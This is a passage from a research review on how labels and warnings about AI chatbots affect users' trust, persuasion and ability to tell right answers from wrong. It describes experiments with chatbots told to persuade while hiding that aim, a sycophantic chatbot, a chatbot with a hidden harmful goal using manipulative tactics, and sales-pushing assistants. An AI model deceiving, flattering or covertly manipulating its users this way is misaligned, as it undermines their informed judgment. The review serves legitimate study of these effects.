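These labels change how people rate a source or its text more readily than they change people's opinions on the issue. The Chinese label lowered trust in the chatbot's intentions but didn't make its arguments noticeably less persuasive. The ChatGPT label made an article seem less accurate but didn't change support for the policy. The experiment with an invented news outlet's reputation had similar results.

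A simple explanation is that before ZhengheAI has written anything, people know little about it beyond its name and country. After three rounds of debate, they have read its arguments and can judge those directly.

Everyone in the British experiment read the article, so we don't know whether it changed anyone's view of universal basic income. If it didn't, there was no persuasive effect for a label to reduce. The American experiment with policy messages is better evidence because Gallegos and colleagues measured support before and after people read the messages.

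Given the difference between ratings and opinions, surveys that ask which country's models people trust will probably overstate the effect of origin labels.

Someone who distrusts a source but accepts its argument because the argument is good is reasoning well. But some answers come with no argument to judge. If a chatbot says that about 300 people died in Beijing in June 1989, most readers have little besides the source to help them evaluate that figure. A label could matter more there than in a debate about social media, where everyone has experience to draw on. None of these persuasion experiments tested factual answers given without an argument.

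At least one experiment found that a label affected how much people remembered, as well as how they rated a message. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) tested public health messages on 1,500 people. Those who learned at the start that AI had written a message found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information, which is harmful if the information was correct. But when the AI's role was hidden and people found out afterwards, their trust in the organisation behind the message fell substantially.

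### Good and bad content under the same label

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested authorship labels on good and bad reasoning. They asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels.

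Comments without fallacies got similar ratings whatever the label, averaging 3.84 out of 5. The ratings of the fallacious ones varied a great deal:

| Label | Rating of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

The AI label made little difference to how people responded to bad reasoning. The gap between their ratings of sound and fallacious comments was about 1.4 points without a label, about 1.3 with the AI label, and only about 0.5 with the human label. People in the two groups whose labels put a human first also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they checked the arguments less carefully. They were just as confident in their ratings as everyone else.

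In fact, humans had written all the comments with some help from AI, so "human with AI assistance" was the only accurate label in the experiment. Even this label made people worse at telling good reasoning from bad, reducing the gap between their judgments of the two by about two-thirds.

Surprisingly, unlabelled comments did no better than ones labelled "AI". Readers may no longer assume that a human wrote an ordinary comment. Even in 2024, only 39% of the people who saw an unlabelled message in the policy experiment thought a human had written it, while 31% thought an AI had and the rest were unsure. If so, readers learn something from a "human" label that they wouldn't assume without one. Whether labelling some items changes trust in the others is a separate question.

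The effect Nahar and colleagues found is surprisingly large, given that Gallegos and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived accuracy between human and AI labels. Wording may explain some of the difference between the studies, because the labels Gallegos and colleagues used described both the human and the AI as experts. Nahar and colleagues' setting was also artificial, since they had introduced participants to logical fallacies beforehand and half of what participants read was fallacious. People less alert to bad arguments might have missed them under any label.

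An experiment in China in the spring of 2024 tested an AI-authorship label on health posts. Each of the 433 participants read eight Weibo-style posts, four true and four false. GPT-4 wrote all of them from a Chinese fact-checking site's articles about rumours. Randomly chosen posts carried a red notice at the top saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

The notice made people worse at telling true posts from false ones. It lowered the credibility ratings of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised those of false posts by about 0.7. People rated true posts 0.8 points higher than false ones without the notice, but rated false posts very slightly higher with it.

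Participants with more negative attitudes to AI penalised true posts more heavily for carrying the label. On food safety, one of the two topics, they were also less inclined to believe false posts that carried the label, but even they found those posts more credible with it than without it.

The researchers suggest that readers see AI as objective and factual, which helps a confident falsehood, but also as cold, which hurts a careful explanation. They think favourable attitudes to AI in China may explain why their result differs from most Western ones. Both explanations are possible, but the experiment tested neither, and it isn't obvious why coldness would hurt only the true posts. The sample was also mostly young and well educated. Because the result is strange and based on only four false posts, it needs replicating before anyone designs a label around it.

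## Does naming a model's slant or motive work better than naming its maker?

Naming a model's slant or motive probably works better than naming its maker if the aim is to weaken a chatbot's influence. Telling people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them, or that it leans against their party, has cut its effect on their opinions by a quarter to a half. Calling the same chatbot Chinese instead of American made no detectable difference. But none of these experiments tested whether people could tell good arguments from bad ones, and in one, the people who resisted the chatbot were mostly resisting the better-supported view.

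The experiments also differ in their chatbots, topics and participants, and none put both an origin label and a constraint label on the same chatbot. The closest comparison used an authorship label instead.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in the UK chat with an OpenAI model about one of 60 policies. The model's instructions were to win support for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to admit that this was its goal. A third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card and a banner saying that they were talking to an AI. For the rest, the card also said, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It named the policy, quoted the instructions and said that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim.

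Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 with the fuller notice. Of the people who saw the AI label, 97.8% remembered it, but it gave them no new information, because at least 98% of every group, including the one with no notice, knew they had been talking to an AI.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a similar result with a much vaguer warning. The warning said that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may emphasise one side of an issue, but did not say that this particular model would. In two studies, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot about housing policy or one of 15 contested political questions, such as the death penalty. The chatbot argued against their initial view, or in a random direction if they started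 near the middle.

The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%), but by only about 2 points out of 100. People without a warning moved 8.4 points on average, so a 48.1% reduction would be about 4 points. The reduction in points is probably smaller because it gives more weight to the larger housing study, where the chatbot seems to have moved people less.

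Some of that movement would have happened without persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again. The chatbot opposed nearly everyone's first answer, so this drift looks like persuasion. A warning wouldn't stop it, so the warning may have removed more than 48% of the real persuasion.

In the second study, some participants also learned which answer the AI had been instructed to promote. This made no detectable difference. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5 (p = 0.86 for the difference). But by a rough calculation, the study could have missed an extra benefit of about 3 points, nearly as large as the effect of the general warning.

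People's trust in generative AI as a whole fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which wasn't statistically significant, and the true fall is unlikely to be more than about 2.4 points. Origin labels had the opposite pattern, changing how people rated the source but not what they thought about the issue.

### Telling people which way it leans

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested a notice about political slant. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six common beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried over three rounds to talk them out of that belief. It was told to argue for the economists' view and not to make up evidence.

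Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training data skewed towards the party they opposed. Republicans read that this could produce "subtle biases against conservative positions", and Democrats read the reverse. A second group read a stronger version, which added political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. A third group read a general notice about bias, which recommended treating the chatbot's answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The control group read nothing about bias.

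Without a notice, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points with the strong notice, or 28% less persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and by 0.93 points with the lighter one, or 23% less. The notice about bias in general had no detectable effect, though it could have cut persuasion by a sixth without the study detecting it. Its effect was significantly smaller than that of either notice that named a direction.

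The transcripts suggest that people kept listening to a chatbot they thought was biased, though DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that they might stop. People who saw the strong notice wrote more and argued back more, and they weren't noticeably more dismissive. A language model judged the arguing and dismissiveness by comparing transcripts in pairs, so those findings are less certain than the word counts.

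### A "Sponsored" label

Paid promotion is the motive chatbot users are most likely to encounter. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended ads to AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people picked one. When it was instructed to push them, 61.2% did. Another group used the chatbot with those same instructions, but was warned beforehand that it would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of them. In that group, 55.5% picked a sponsored book.

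The difference of 5.7 points wasn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval: a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1). The chatbot's sales talk had added about 34 points to what placement alone achieved, so the labels removed roughly a sixth of its effect, and probably not much more than a third. A halving like the one in the political experiments is therefore unlikely, but a cut of 28%, as in the experiment on economic beliefs, is still possible. That would be about 9.5 points, and Salvi and colleagues had recruited enough people to detect a difference of about 10. They also ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, so they couldn't randomly assign people to the two versions.

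The labels did help people recognise which books the chatbot was promoting. Salvi and colleagues asked whether the chatbot had seemed biased and, if so, towards which books. They scored each person by the share of the named books that were sponsored, and gave a zero to anyone who had noticed no bias. With labels, the average rose from 17.9% to 35.1%. Even the higher figure looks low for books labelled "Sponsored", but someone could easily see the label and not think of the chatbot as biased.

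Salvi and colleagues suspect that the label had so little effect because it identified the product as an advertisement without making clear that the chatbot's friendly advice was part of it. Sometimes the models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Why do some notices work and others not?

Both pairs of researchers who warned people about persuasion expected the warning to work through persuasion knowledge. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright, who set out the theory in 1994, argued that people respond differently to a message once they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them. Forewarning people lets them look for flaws from the first sentence.

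The evidence fits this account. People who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's fuller notice were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them and reported arguing back more in their heads, but they weren't significantly angrier. However, they answered these questions after giving their final opinion on the policy, so their answers can't show that arguing back caused the resistance.

A slant may still influence people who notice it on their own. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans used a chatbot with a hidden liberal or conservative slant, built on GPT-3.5, a much older model. About 54% of the people given a slanted chatbot noticed the slant, and it seemed to influence them as much as those who didn't notice. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and people who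 notice a slant may differ from others in many ways. They may also have noticed only after they had read the chatbot's arguments.

Even an explicit notice can fail to reduce a chatbot's influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Those who saw the banner trusted the chatbot a little less and found it less objective, but they were about as sure as the other participants that they had been in the right, and no more willing to make amends. The experiment could have missed a small effect, and because everyone talked to a flattering chatbot, we can't tell what share of the flattery's influence the banner removed.

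At the other extreme, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that points out manipulative tactics during the conversation, such as false scarcity or an appeal to authority, and explains what hidden aim each might serve. Among 488 participants who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, those with the interface moved 78% less towards that goal than those without it. In an earlier trial, one participant felt "it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how" until the tags named the behaviour.

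These are the main results together:

| Experiment | What the notice named | Effect on the chatbot's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | That it is an AI | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Its goal and instructions | Cut by about half |
| Orchinik and Rand | That models can have orders to persuade | Cut by about half |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Bias in general | None detected |
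| DiGiuseppe and Robison | A lean against the reader's party | Cut by 23% to 28% |
| Salvi and colleagues | Which books were sponsored | Cut by about a sixth, not significant |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A habit of agreeing with the user | None detected |
| Smith and colleagues | Each tactic as it appeared | Cut by 78% |

One explanation is that a notice has to name a motive or a tactic, because a category such as "AI" or "Sponsored" leaves people to work out what it means for the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested part of this with two notices that looked alike and appeared in the same places, but they can't say which of the additions mattered. Some people may have reacted mainly to learning that the chatbot had been told to conceal its purpose. Nobody has tested a "Sponsored" label against a sentence such as "This assistant has been told to talk you into buying these books".

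The evidence on naming the direction of a model's slant seems contradictory. Doing so added no detectable effect to Orchinik and Rand's warning, but DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice didn't work without it. The likely reason is that their general notices, which named no direction, were very different. Orchinik and Rand's mentioned motives and manipulation, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's almost reassured users by saying that developers design these systems to give balanced answers and try to reduce bias. If this explanation is right, suspecting a motive matters more than knowing which way the chatbot will push, but testing that would require an experiment that varies the two independently.

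Party identity might also explain why the notice about the other party worked. DiGiuseppe and Robison checked whether strong partisans, or people who particularly dislike the other side, reacted more than others. They found no significant difference, nor did it matter whether the participant's own party favours the mistaken belief. These checks are less reliable than the main result because they divide the sample into smaller groups, but they suggest that the notice works on more than a few committed partisans.

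People may defend political opinions more readily than a choice of novel. That could explain the weak result for books, but no experiment has used the same notice for both. The explanation may also be too simple, because in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment the notice worked about as well on people who already supported the policy as on those who opposed it. Its effect doesn't seem to depend on people having an opposing view to defend.

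Timing can't fully explain the difference either. The political notices appeared before the conversation, whereas a "Sponsored" label sits beside an item. But Salvi and colleagues' participants had also read a warning beforehand, and the banner about flattery failed even though it was visible throughout the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that flattery may be harder to discount because it concerns the user's own conduct, or because it works by making people feel understood, which the banner didn't change.

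### What if the chatbot is right?

A notice improves calibration only if it makes people resist bad arguments more than good ones. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot defended what most economists believe, and a notice warning of bias made people less likely to accept it. Among participants who started out with a mistaken belief, 34.4% gave it up completely when they saw no notice, compared with 22.1% when they saw the strong notice. The strong notice therefore led about 12 more people in every 100 to keep at least some of their mistaken belief.

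In the report's terms, that is a rise in underreliance. The chatbot never argued for a mistaken belief, so the experiment can't measure overreliance or, therefore, discernment. ChatGPT decided how to argue for the economists' view, and some of its arguments may have deserved resistance, but people who read the notice had no way of knowing which ones. They also became slightly less trusting of AI chatbots in general and less willing to use one to challenge their opinions again, so the harm could extend to later conversations.

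A warning that makes people discount whatever a chatbot says would make chatbots less able to change people's minds with facts, which is one of the more useful things they can do. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes earlier research in which chatbots weakened false beliefs by answering people's own arguments with evidence. The effect disappeared when researchers told the chatbot to persuade without evidence.

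The other experiments don't show people separating good arguments from bad ones either. Many of Orchinik and Rand's questions have no correct answer, so moving less towards the chatbot's position on them doesn't make people more or less accurate. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the rest. Smith and colleagues' chatbot always had a harmful goal, so rejecting all of its advice would have looked like success.

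In the housing study, the chatbot used factual arguments with some people and emotional appeals with others. If the warning had made people more discerning, we might expect it to protect them more against the emotional appeals, but Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation in its effect across topics and types of argument. This is only a small hint, because the estimates for individual topics are imprecise and factual arguments can mislead too.

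Someone who favours these warnings could accept all this and still think them worthwhile. If a campaign can pay for a chatbot that argues one side to millions of people, its success depends more on money and access than on being right. Halving the chatbot's influence protects people from whoever runs the campaign, and that protection may justify losing some accurate persuasion.

This argument is much stronger for putting the warning on campaign chatbots than for putting it on every assistant. Suppose all conversations are equally persuasive and a warning halves the effect of each one. On an ordinary assistant that is right 90% of the time, the warning would prevent nine times as much movement towards the truth as towards error. On a campaign chatbot that is right half the time, it would prevent equal amounts of each, so it would be worth having if error does more harm than the truth does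 good.

An experiment could test whether people have to make this trade-off. Researchers would randomly assign people to a chatbot that argues for a claim known to be true or one that argues for a claim known to be false, and show half of each group the same warning. Both chatbots would have instructions to persuade, so the warning would be accurate in every case. The true and false claims would need to seem about equally plausible beforehand, or people could tell them apart without listening to the arguments.

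The warning would raise discernment only if acceptance of the false claims fell further than acceptance of the true ones. Measuring the difference between the two falls takes about four times as many participants as measuring the warning's effect on one kind of conversation with the same precision, which may be one reason researchers tend to study only persuasion. Orchinik and Rand say future work should look for ways to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general.

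### What could a notice truthfully say?

Some constraints on an AI's answers are documented. A company that takes money to promote a product has a contract, and an operator that tells its chatbot to win support for a policy has written the instruction down. A label such as "This assistant earns a commission on the hotels it recommends" would be true and specific, and the user would know which advice to check. A label could state a knowledge cutoff just as easily.

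Other constraints are harder to describe accurately. Whoever writes a notice about a government's content rules usually won't know which answers the rules changed. Describing a habit such as flattery requires testing, and the results may not hold for the next version of the model. Political slant is the hardest to describe, because it can vary with the topic and language of the question, and people disagree about what counts as neutral.

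Even a simple statement of purpose is reliable only if the company that writes it is honest. People running a covert influence campaign won't disclose its purpose, and a dishonest operator could describe its sales assistant as a neutral guide. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising. Those rules require advertisers to identify political ads and name the sponsor, but they don't cover chatbots.

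Politicians can also use notices about slant to discredit a chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Republicans that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right, and the notices weakened its influence on both groups. Afterwards they told all participants that research on the direction of such biases was still inconclusive. So a notice can work even if it is wrong about a model's slant. A politician who wants supporters to ignore a chatbot's corrections may only need to tell them that it favours the other side. President Trump has already called AI "woke", and some Democrats have criticised it for reproducing racial and gender bias.

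Checking each statement for accuracy wouldn't solve this problem, because the donations and photographs in the strong notices were all genuine. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose different ones for each party's supporters. Showing everyone the same notice would prevent that, but "This model leans left" might reassure readers on the left while warning those on the right, much as state-media labels seem to help outlets from countries that readers like. Nobody in the experiment read that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so we don't know how large any reassuring effect would be.

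## Do warnings about errors help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

The standard notice that AI can make mistakes is the same under every answer, so it can't help a reader tell which answers are right. Longer warnings reduce trust further without making people more sure of when to rely on the model. The aids with the best evidence for helping people tell right answers from wrong ones either give them something to check or adapt to how much they already trust the AI. The effects of these aids are modest.

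### Generic disclaimers and fuller warnings

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared the usual one-line warning with a much more thorough one. They showed 500 American adults five scripted conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions on subjects such as arthritis and loneliness. For 116 people, the only warning was "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first went through a set of cards. Each card named a risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it, and people had to wait five seconds before moving on.

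Trust in AI for health information averaged 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards (d = −0.45). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about the risks of language models in general (d = −0.26). Explaining why language models make such errors had at most a small additional effect.

With the cards, people were slightly less confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions (3.85 against 3.97), but the difference wasn't significant. Zhou and colleagues had expected the cards to increase confidence.

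Results varied between people around that average. Everyone had answered two questions testing their knowledge of AI, and in the disclaimer group, those who knew least trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to rely on them. The cards brought their trust and confidence closer to those of better-informed people. Only people who already knew more became more confident after reading the cards, while people who dislike effortful thinking became less confident. Losing confidence isn't necessarily bad, since people who overrate their judgment should be less sure of it.

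The effect also depended on the task. The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions (d = −0.29) and for help with living with a condition (d = −0.30). They made little difference for lifestyle advice or companionship, and people preferred the chatbot for companionship whatever they had read. This pattern could be sensible if factual errors are the main danger, but the experiment didn't measure how good the chatbot was at each task. It also didn't test whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

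Many participants wrote that they would verify important information, but rarely said what they would verify or how. One explained away the bad examples with "I pay $20 a month for Chat GPT".

Every group saw some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show whether the standard line has any effect. The line might backfire with some readers. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small exploratory survey, found that some people took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty.

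*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) scored people's decisions. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered first on their own and then with good or bad advice from GPT-4o. Some saw a permanent disclaimer urging them to verify the advice.

The disclaimer helped people judge when to follow the advice on the logic questions but not on the jar questions. This may be because people can reread an argument but can't count beans hidden in a photograph. There were only two logic questions, so the benefit may not extend to others.

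Bo and colleagues also tested two other aids, described below. Overall, the three aids made people less likely to follow bad advice, but also less likely to follow good advice. In some cases, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had decided correctly.

### Learning from feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn how far to trust a chatbot by finding out which of its answers were right.

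In the third, students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability, facts and logic. About half of the 420 students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5 and answered them again. In the first four discussions, GPT-4.5 always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. Some students were told the correct answer after each discussion and others weren't.

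The fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. These are the shares of students it persuaded:

| | Assistant previously right | Assistant previously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students clearly distinguished the reliable assistant from the unreliable one when they had feedback. Without it, the difference was not significant, and the unreliable assistant did at least as well as the reliable one.

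But the 67% is also a failure. Those students gave up a correct answer because an assistant that had been right four times now gave a wrong one. They had learned how reliable the assistant was, but they couldn't use that to judge whether its next answer was right.

The first experiment shows this more directly. All the students received feedback, and the final question was one they felt unsure about. The assistant always disagreed with them and was right about half the time. It persuaded 76% of students when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, so they showed no sign of telling right answers from wrong ones.

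Everyone who talked to the assistant had also read a warning, similar to the disclaimer on commercial chatbots, that it "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. Even so, when students got no feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row talked nearly half of them out of a correct answer. The warning may have helped a little, but its effect is unknown because every group saw it.

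Students seemed to notice some bad arguments. In the first four discussions of the third experiment, when students got no feedback, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet on the fifth question, students who had talked to the bad assistant were no more resistant to persuasion than the others. They may have rejected individual arguments without concluding that the assistant was unreliable.

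People's prior knowledge also mattered. Jones and colleagues combined the discussions in which an assistant's record gave no clue to whether it was right. When assistants argued for the truth, they persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with them, compared with 71% when they argued for a falsehood. The estimated gap was about 17 percentage points for people who had been 90% confident in their answer and about 1 point for those who had been 50% confident. People who are unsure of an answer seem least able to spot a chatbot's mistakes, even though they have the most reason to ask one.

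### What a label would have to replace

Chatbot users seldom get feedback as prompt and clear as the students did. They often ask about things they don't know, so they can't recognise an error. They may take years to find out that financial advice was bad, and a job application can fail for many reasons other than the chatbot's advice. Some historical and political questions never get a definite answer.

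To be useful, a label would have to replace that missing feedback with a track record, such as "In tests, this model got four in ten questions on this subject wrong". The warning "AI can make mistakes" can't do this because it is equally true of reliable and unreliable assistants. An origin label does so only for readers who already know the maker's record.

People could see a track-record label before the first answer, which would be an advantage over feedback because trust tends to start high. In the first experiment, the unreliable assistant initially persuaded 56% of the students who disagreed with it, and still persuaded 35% after three rounds of feedback. In the fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

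Even a label that worked as well as feedback would not protect people from a good model's mistakes. That would require information that changes from one answer to the next.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Links are the most familiar information of that kind. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 Americans difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta gave a bare answer or added an explanation, three links, or both. Discernment is the difference between the two agreement rates:

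| What Theta gave | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +0.05 |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | +0.03 |

Discernment starts below zero because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. The wrong answers therefore tended to sound more plausible than the right ones.

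Explanations made both right and wrong answers more convincing. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as a good label should. Sources raised discernment by 0.16, but people were still barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The benefit was much clearer when people opened the links. When they did, they accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones. When they had links but didn't open any, they accepted 75% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones. People who click may already be more careful, so clicking may not explain the whole difference. Most people, 189 of the 308, never opened a link.

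Sources also made people more confident in wrong answers. On a seven-point scale, confidence after a wrong answer averaged 4.92 without sources or an explanation and 5.43 with sources alone. Some participants said the mere presence of links made Theta seem more credible.

That is worrying because these links were unusually good. All were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work showing that AI search engines often make statements their sources don't support. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites an experiment in which citations increased trust even when they gave the claim little support. It also mentions *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case in which a judge sanctioned lawyers for submitting court decisions that an AI had invented.

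Readers can sometimes find an error using only the answer itself. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

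So contradictions helped, but most people either missed them or accepted the answer anyway. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight them. None of Theta's right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how much harm highlighting would do when a right answer comes with an explanation that contradicts itself.

### Uncertainty and stated accuracy

A chatbot can also show how uncertain its answer is. Bo and colleagues tested three aids, one of which highlighted the words the model was least certain about. That aid had the least effect on reliance, and it lowered people's opinion of the advice.

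The highlighting is also easy to misread, because it measures the model's uncertainty about which word to write next, not about whether the claim is true. A model may give "big" and "large" similar probabilities and then give a false date a high probability.

The third aid gave people reasoning that implied an answer without stating it. This helped them stick with their own answer when the AI was wrong, but they took significantly longer. Like the highlighting, it didn't improve their overall ability to judge when to follow the advice.

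An AI can also express uncertainty in ordinary words, such as "I'm not sure, but". Kim and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed, because some expressions of uncertainty helped people rely on AI appropriately and others did not.

A stated accuracy rate describes a model's past performance. Jones and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on systems described as more accurate. This is sensible when choosing between models, but a stated rate, like any fixed label, can't help people tell which of a model's answers are right.

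A confidence figure that varies from answer to answer can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In most of its experiments, *Adjust for Trust* used a simulated assistant that gave such a figure, between 50% and 95%, with each piece of advice. In the calibrated version, advice marked 80% was right about 80% of the time. By a simple calculation, someone who knew nothing about the subject and accepted only advice marked above 72.5% would accept about 58% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, for a discernment of 0.28.

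That person would also reject about 31 right answers in every 100, so the rule is useful only if they then check the rejected answers elsewhere. Everyone in the study saw the figures, so the study can't show how much the figures helped in practice.

Warnings about errors didn't prevent mistakes. In one experiment, doctors making diagnoses with a calibrated assistant accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

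### Help that adapts to the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust* tested an assistant that changed its behaviour according to the user's trust. Participants rated their trust out of 10 after each question. If the rating was below 5, the assistant explained its next recommendation. If the rating was above 8, the assistant gave reasons its next recommendation might be wrong.

One experiment compared an ordinary assistant with an adaptive one, using a real language model and school science questions, with 30 people in each group. When trust was low, underreliance was 65.1% with the ordinary assistant and 44.4% with the adaptive one. When trust was high, overreliance was 56.4% with the ordinary assistant and 42.4% with the adaptive one. Across both situations, discernment was about 0.17 with the ordinary assistant and 0.32 with the adaptive one.

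The assistant had no information about which of its answers were right, so it couldn't have achieved this by warning people only about its mistakes. It seems to have made people consider the advice more carefully when they were inclined to accept or dismiss it automatically. Giving everyone the same kind of explanation every time worked less well. A ten-second wait before deciding also helped when people's trust was high, but showing "AI is thinking" when their trust was low did not.

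This would be hard to copy in an ordinary chatbot. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, which real users rarely do, and they repeatedly reported how much they trusted the assistant. Attempts to infer their trust from the interaction instead often failed to identify when it was very high or very low.

### How often people check

Laboratory participants know they are being studied. To see what people do in ordinary use, Biswas and Lin examined 489,283 exchanges from conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to contribute to research. In 368,644 of these, the user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of those replies, and carried on without visibly questioning it in the rest.

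The true rate of checking could be higher or lower. The records don't show whether someone opened a link or searched elsewhere, and they exclude people who took the answer and left.

People questioned some kinds of answer more than others. Biswas and Lin compared how often users checked or disputed an answer with how often they carried on, after allowing for differences such as topic and length. A ratio above 1 means that people did so more often when the feature was present:

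| Feature of the answer | Asking for support | Disputing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Partial refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |

The estimates for web addresses come from a less detailed model because few answers contained one. People also checked and disputed answers with disclaimers more often. None of this shows that the features caused people to question the answers, because a chatbot may add a disclaimer or express doubt when the question is harder. Biswas and Lin also didn't assess whether the answers were correct, so we can't tell whether the ones people questioned were wrong.

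Users checked answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, they questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing.

Most answers gave users little they could check. The researchers' software detected appeals to research, experts or other outside authorities in 31.9% of answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. The software sometimes misclassified other language as an appeal to authority, but even after a rough correction for this, appeals were about 16 times as common as web addresses. A label reading "Based on official sources" would add another appeal to authority unless it linked to the sources.

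### How the aids compare

The table shows each aid's effect on overreliance, underreliance and discernment. It includes three kinds of label from earlier sections. "Not measured" means the studies discussed here don't provide the result. Effect sizes aren't comparable across studies because the tasks and measures differ.

| Aid | Overreliance | Underreliance | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI can make mistakes" | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
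| Cards explaining risks | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Permanent reminder to verify | Fell in some tests | Tended to rise | Better on logic questions only |
| Feedback on earlier answers | Fell with a bad model, rose with a good one | Not measured | None within a model on uncertain questions |
| Explanation | Rose from 78% to 83% | Fell from 33% to 22% | −0.11 to −0.05 |
| Sources | Fell from 78% to 68% | Fell from 33% to 27% | −0.11 to +0.05 |
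| Explanation and sources | Little change, 78% to 77% | Fell from 33% to 20% | −0.11 to +0.03 |
| Visible contradiction | Fell from 83% to 70% | Not measured | Not measured |
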